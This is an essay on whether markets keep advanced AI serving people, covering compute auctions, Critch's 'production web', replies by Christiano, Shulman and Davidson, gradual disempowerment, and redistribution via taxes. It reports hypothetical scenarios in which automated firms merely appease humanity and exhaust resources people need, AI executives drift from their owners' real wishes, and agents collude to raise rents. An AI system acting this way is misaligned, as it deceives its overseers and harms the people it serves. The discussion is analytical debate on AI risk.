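The best defense of the auction is that a firm's money comes from somebody. If the firm will use the hour to make something that 100 people value at $6 each, one household loses out so that a hundred people can benefit. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) extends this reasoning to an economy run entirely by AI, which should give people what they want "as indicated by the purchases that they make". It draws on the economist Leonid Kantorovich, who showed that a certain kind of central planning is essentially equivalent to a free market of profit-seeking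 companies. But the goal is consumption weighted by price, so a person with no money has no influence on what the economy produces. The paper also assumes from the start that the economy's goal is to meet human demand, which is what the market argument needs to establish.

*The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a critical blog post, points out that truly abundant computing would not need an auction. Zuckerberg accepts that computing power will always be finite, and argues that people will therefore keep their jobs because computing will be better spent on valuable inventions than on automating existing work. But the more those inventions are worth, the more a household has to bid, and the more expensive a free service becomes to provide. Giving a billion people one minute a day would cost Meta about $0.8 billion a day in lost sales at $50 an hour, and $8.3 billion at $500.

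A household that loses one auction may still be able to buy computing time. If firms want only 900 of the 1,000 hours available, the household can buy one of the remaining 100. Better software might also do the job in six minutes, which would cost $50 even at the firm's price. But the same efficiency can reduce the value of people's own work. If six minutes of computing can also do a bookkeeper's work for the day, no employer needs to pay a bookkeeper more than $50 a day.

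### The production web

The advertising firm still sells to people, though indirectly. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch described how companies could increasingly serve one another instead of people.

In Critch's story, software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them. Companies that keep human managers decide more slowly and fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another, until together they can operate without outside input. Critch calls this network the production web. Its human workers leave with generous retirement packages, and people everywhere have plenty of cheap goods.

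Customers have little to complain about at this stage, but even the companies' board members can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Low prices also make it hard to bring a legal case, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers. Eventually the companies no longer need to appease anyone. They use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until people can't survive.

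Critch tells other versions in which engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate quickly enough to keep up. They all end the same way, because competitive pressure pushes every company in the same direction no matter who takes each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Repairing or shutting down a single AI system would therefore not be enough to change the outcome.

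### What the owners would do

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied that the companies in this story are failing their own shareholders. A company whose AI was aligned with its owners would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. But the profits would still belong to the owners, who could spend them on food and clean water. If the company was heading for disaster, its AI chief executive would tell the board. Christiano thinks competition explains why companies produce and invest so much, but not why the proceeds stop reaching people.

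Critch answered that the boards would already have told their AI executives to carry on without these conversations. Regular meetings keep an AI executive close to what its board wants, but they slow the company down. Every board wishes all companies would keep the meetings, but none wants its own company to be the only slow one. Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its owners happy day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a central example of misalignment.

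Much therefore depends on how far oversight slows a company's growth. Suppose rival companies grow by 30% a year. If oversight reduces one company's growth to 29%, that company takes about 90 years to fall to half its original size relative to its rivals, which leaves time to negotiate. If oversight reduces its growth to 20%, this takes less than nine years.

Christiano thought the cost would be low. He estimated that someone who saved 95% of their income while everyone else saved 99% would lose about half of their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. The loss falls to about 31% if wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate. Carl Shulman, a coauthor of the early race model, added that a few governments control a large share of the world's economy and already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than extinction. He argued that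 these governments would see the danger and act if they had honest AI advisers. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out.

Christiano and Shulman give good reasons to doubt the story's ending if alignment works well, but these don't support the argument that market competition keeps AI friendly. In their account, people are safe because they own or govern the companies. An AI's perfect alignment with its shareholders doesn't protect someone who owns no shares and has little to spend.

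### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry from the economy to culture and government. They argue that these systems serve people partly because of explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because they can't function without people. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy and content, even if its leaders don't care about them. If AI can replace people in enough roles, this dependence disappears, and explicit control may weaken too.

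This can happen without any AI seeking power. A company replaces staff to cut costs, a ministry follows AI advice because it is better, and readers choose AI-written stories because they enjoy them. Each loss of influence makes the others harder to resist, since companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and persuasion. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. The market argument can still hold under some relative disempowerment, because even a small group of customers may be worth serving.

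Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, disputes the economic part of the argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that even if nobody earns wages, people will own the capital, and AI can invest for them. If AI systems don't earn wages either, all income goes to human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can quickly make more of them, which may push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left.

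For AI systems to become the main buyers, they would need money of their own. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which robots become legal persons, join the workforce and overtake people as both producers and consumers, and stock markets come to depend mostly on industries in which robots serve robots. Davidson doesn't see why competition would lead to this, since an owner can compete just as hard by having an AI earn money for the owner.

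Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a few people. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The leaders of a few governments and companies would have strong reasons to protect their own power, and truthful AI could warn them and help them cooperate. For most customers, though, losing their influence to a small elite would be nearly as serious as losing it to machines.

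Kulveit has replied that formal ownership may not bring control. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but he has little say in how much it collects or how the government spends the money. Kulveit expects the AI systems of large institutions to serve those institutions rather than the people nominally in charge. The comparison is imperfect because English kings lost power by force rather than gradually, with Parliament's side beheading one and driving out another. But the comparison still shows a gap in Davidson's argument, since an owner's income depends on the state continuing to enforce property rights.

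Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about culture. Davidson thinks people with money will still decide what sells, and that others will copy those whose choices help them flourish. Kulveit objects that culture forms people's preferences. If AI produces most of what people read and watch, it influences what they want to buy, and companies could then be meeting demand that their own products created.

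Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such gradual scenarios include feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out the strikes, protests and political movements that have redirected earlier technologies. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could alone cause major conflict before it arrives. This makes it less likely that people will lose power without a fight, but it does little to support the market argument, because boycotts are only a small part of the resistance he has in mind. Strikes also work best while employers still need the workers.

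### Can personal agents check one another?

Zuckerberg argues that billions of personal agents will counter concentrated power by checking one another, which he compares to the balance of power in democratic government.

Constitutions create that balance by giving powerful institutions specific powers over one another, not merely by having several of them. A legislature can refuse to fund a war, and a court can strike down an order. Markets also rely on courts to enforce contracts and on competition authorities to break up cartels. Serious Insights argues that without such rules, competing interests can just as easily produce collusion or an arms race. The couple's agent has no right to inspect a bank's agent and no power to stop it.

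Rival agents can also harm bystanders while serving their own users well. Suppose two neighbors are in court over a fence, and their agents file 500 motions each where human lawyers would have filed five. The extra motions cancel out, so neither neighbor gains, but everyone else using that court waits longer. Agents can also harm others by cooperating. If the agents of two landlords work out that both landlords earn more when neither cuts the rent, their tenants pay more than they would if the landlords competed. In cybersecurity, an attacker needs only one weakness, while defenders have to protect everything, so equally capable agents on both sides don't guarantee safety.

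Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long argued for decentralized AI, raised a more basic objection on the day the essay appeared. He argues that a balance of power among the users of a system is different from a balance of power over the system (Shimabukuro, 2026). If every agent runs on Meta's computers under Meta's licenses, people have access but not power. He called this "home ownership in a company town". A company with that control could change every agent overnight without having to persuade any of them.

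Agents that share a model may also fail together. Suppose five agents check a contract that contains a dangerous clause, and each has a 10% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it once in 100,000 such contracts. If half of each agent's mistakes come from a flaw they all share, all five miss it about once in 20. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that such a failure looks like successful checking, because every agent confidently reaches the same conclusion. Using models from different companies helps only partly, because their errors are correlated too.

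Zuckerberg has partial answers. He wants several leading labs whose models have different values, and Meta released two open models on the day he published the essay. Shimabukuro reports that one, Muse Glimmer, is small enough to run on a personal computer. A household that runs its own model depends much less on Meta, but it would be using a small model against institutions with large ones. *All Watched Over* (2026) observes that AI is moving into ever larger data centers, while computers in the 1970s were becoming smaller and more widely distributed. People who need a larger model would be better protected if they could take their agent's memory to another company.

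### Keeping people as customers

Labor's share of income is one indication of how much of people's purchasing power still comes from work. In the United States, employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of gross domestic income, a share that has fallen since peaking around 1970. The share is higher when it includes the work of self-employed people, which helps explain why Kulveit and colleagues used about 60%.

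The decline began long before modern AI, so it doesn't prove that AI is replacing workers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites economist Matthew Rognlie's earlier finding that much of the rise in capital's share came from housing and from companies setting prices further above their costs. It also describes the evidence as mixed on whether AI is already displacing workers across the whole economy.

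A falling labor share doesn't have to leave people without money, because they can also live on what they own or on government payments. Imagine an economy of 100 people with a total income of $10 million. Wages make up 60% of it, and everyone earns the same wage. The rest goes to owners of capital, and the ten richest people own 80% of the capital. Full automation then triples total income to $30 million and eliminates wages. The table shows what happens to the other 90 people.

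| | Average income of the 90 | Their share of all income |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $68,900 | 62% |
| After automation, no tax | $66,700 | 20% |
| After automation, 25% tax shared equally | $125,000 | 38% |
| After automation, 50% tax shared equally | $183,300 | 55% |

Without a tax, the 90 are only slightly poorer than before, but their influence as customers has fallen by two thirds. A 25% tax nearly doubles their original income but still leaves them with a much smaller share than before. Their higher income matters more than their smaller share for goods that companies can make cheaply in any quantity, and the 90 would live well. But the ten would often outbid them for things in limited supply, such as land or computing time at auction.

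Broader ownership would have the same effect as the tax. If all 100 people owned equal shares, each would receive $300,000, and companies would have as much reason as ever to please ordinary customers. A public fund could hold shares for everyone, or governments could give people shares before automation makes them expensive.

Taxes and public funds depend on politics. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI use by the token and urges governments to start while they still depend on their citizens' work. It compares a government funded by AI revenue to oil states, which it argues have little incentive to look after their people. The comparison is too bleak in places. Saudi Arabia has funded extensive public services with oil money, though its citizens have little say in government. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained a strong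 one, which supports the case for acting early.

People might also keep earning money because other people want their work. Zuckerberg predicts new jobs for designers of custom toys, creators of games and personal biologists who develop treatments with AI. *Creative destruction* (2026) distinguishes between buying something because human help makes it better and buying it because human involvement is valued for its own sake. Only the second reason remains if AI becomes better at everything. It could support many musicians, carers and teachers, but if a few owners had most of the spending money, those workers would depend on the owners' tastes.

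A mix of wages, dividends and public payments could therefore keep ordinary people in the market even after AI does most of the work. If the couple lost their jobs and each received $125,000 from the economy in the example, they could still cancel an agent that forgot the electricity bill, and its maker would want them back. Companies don't have to compete for customers who have nothing to spend, so the couple would need their votes to protect the payments.
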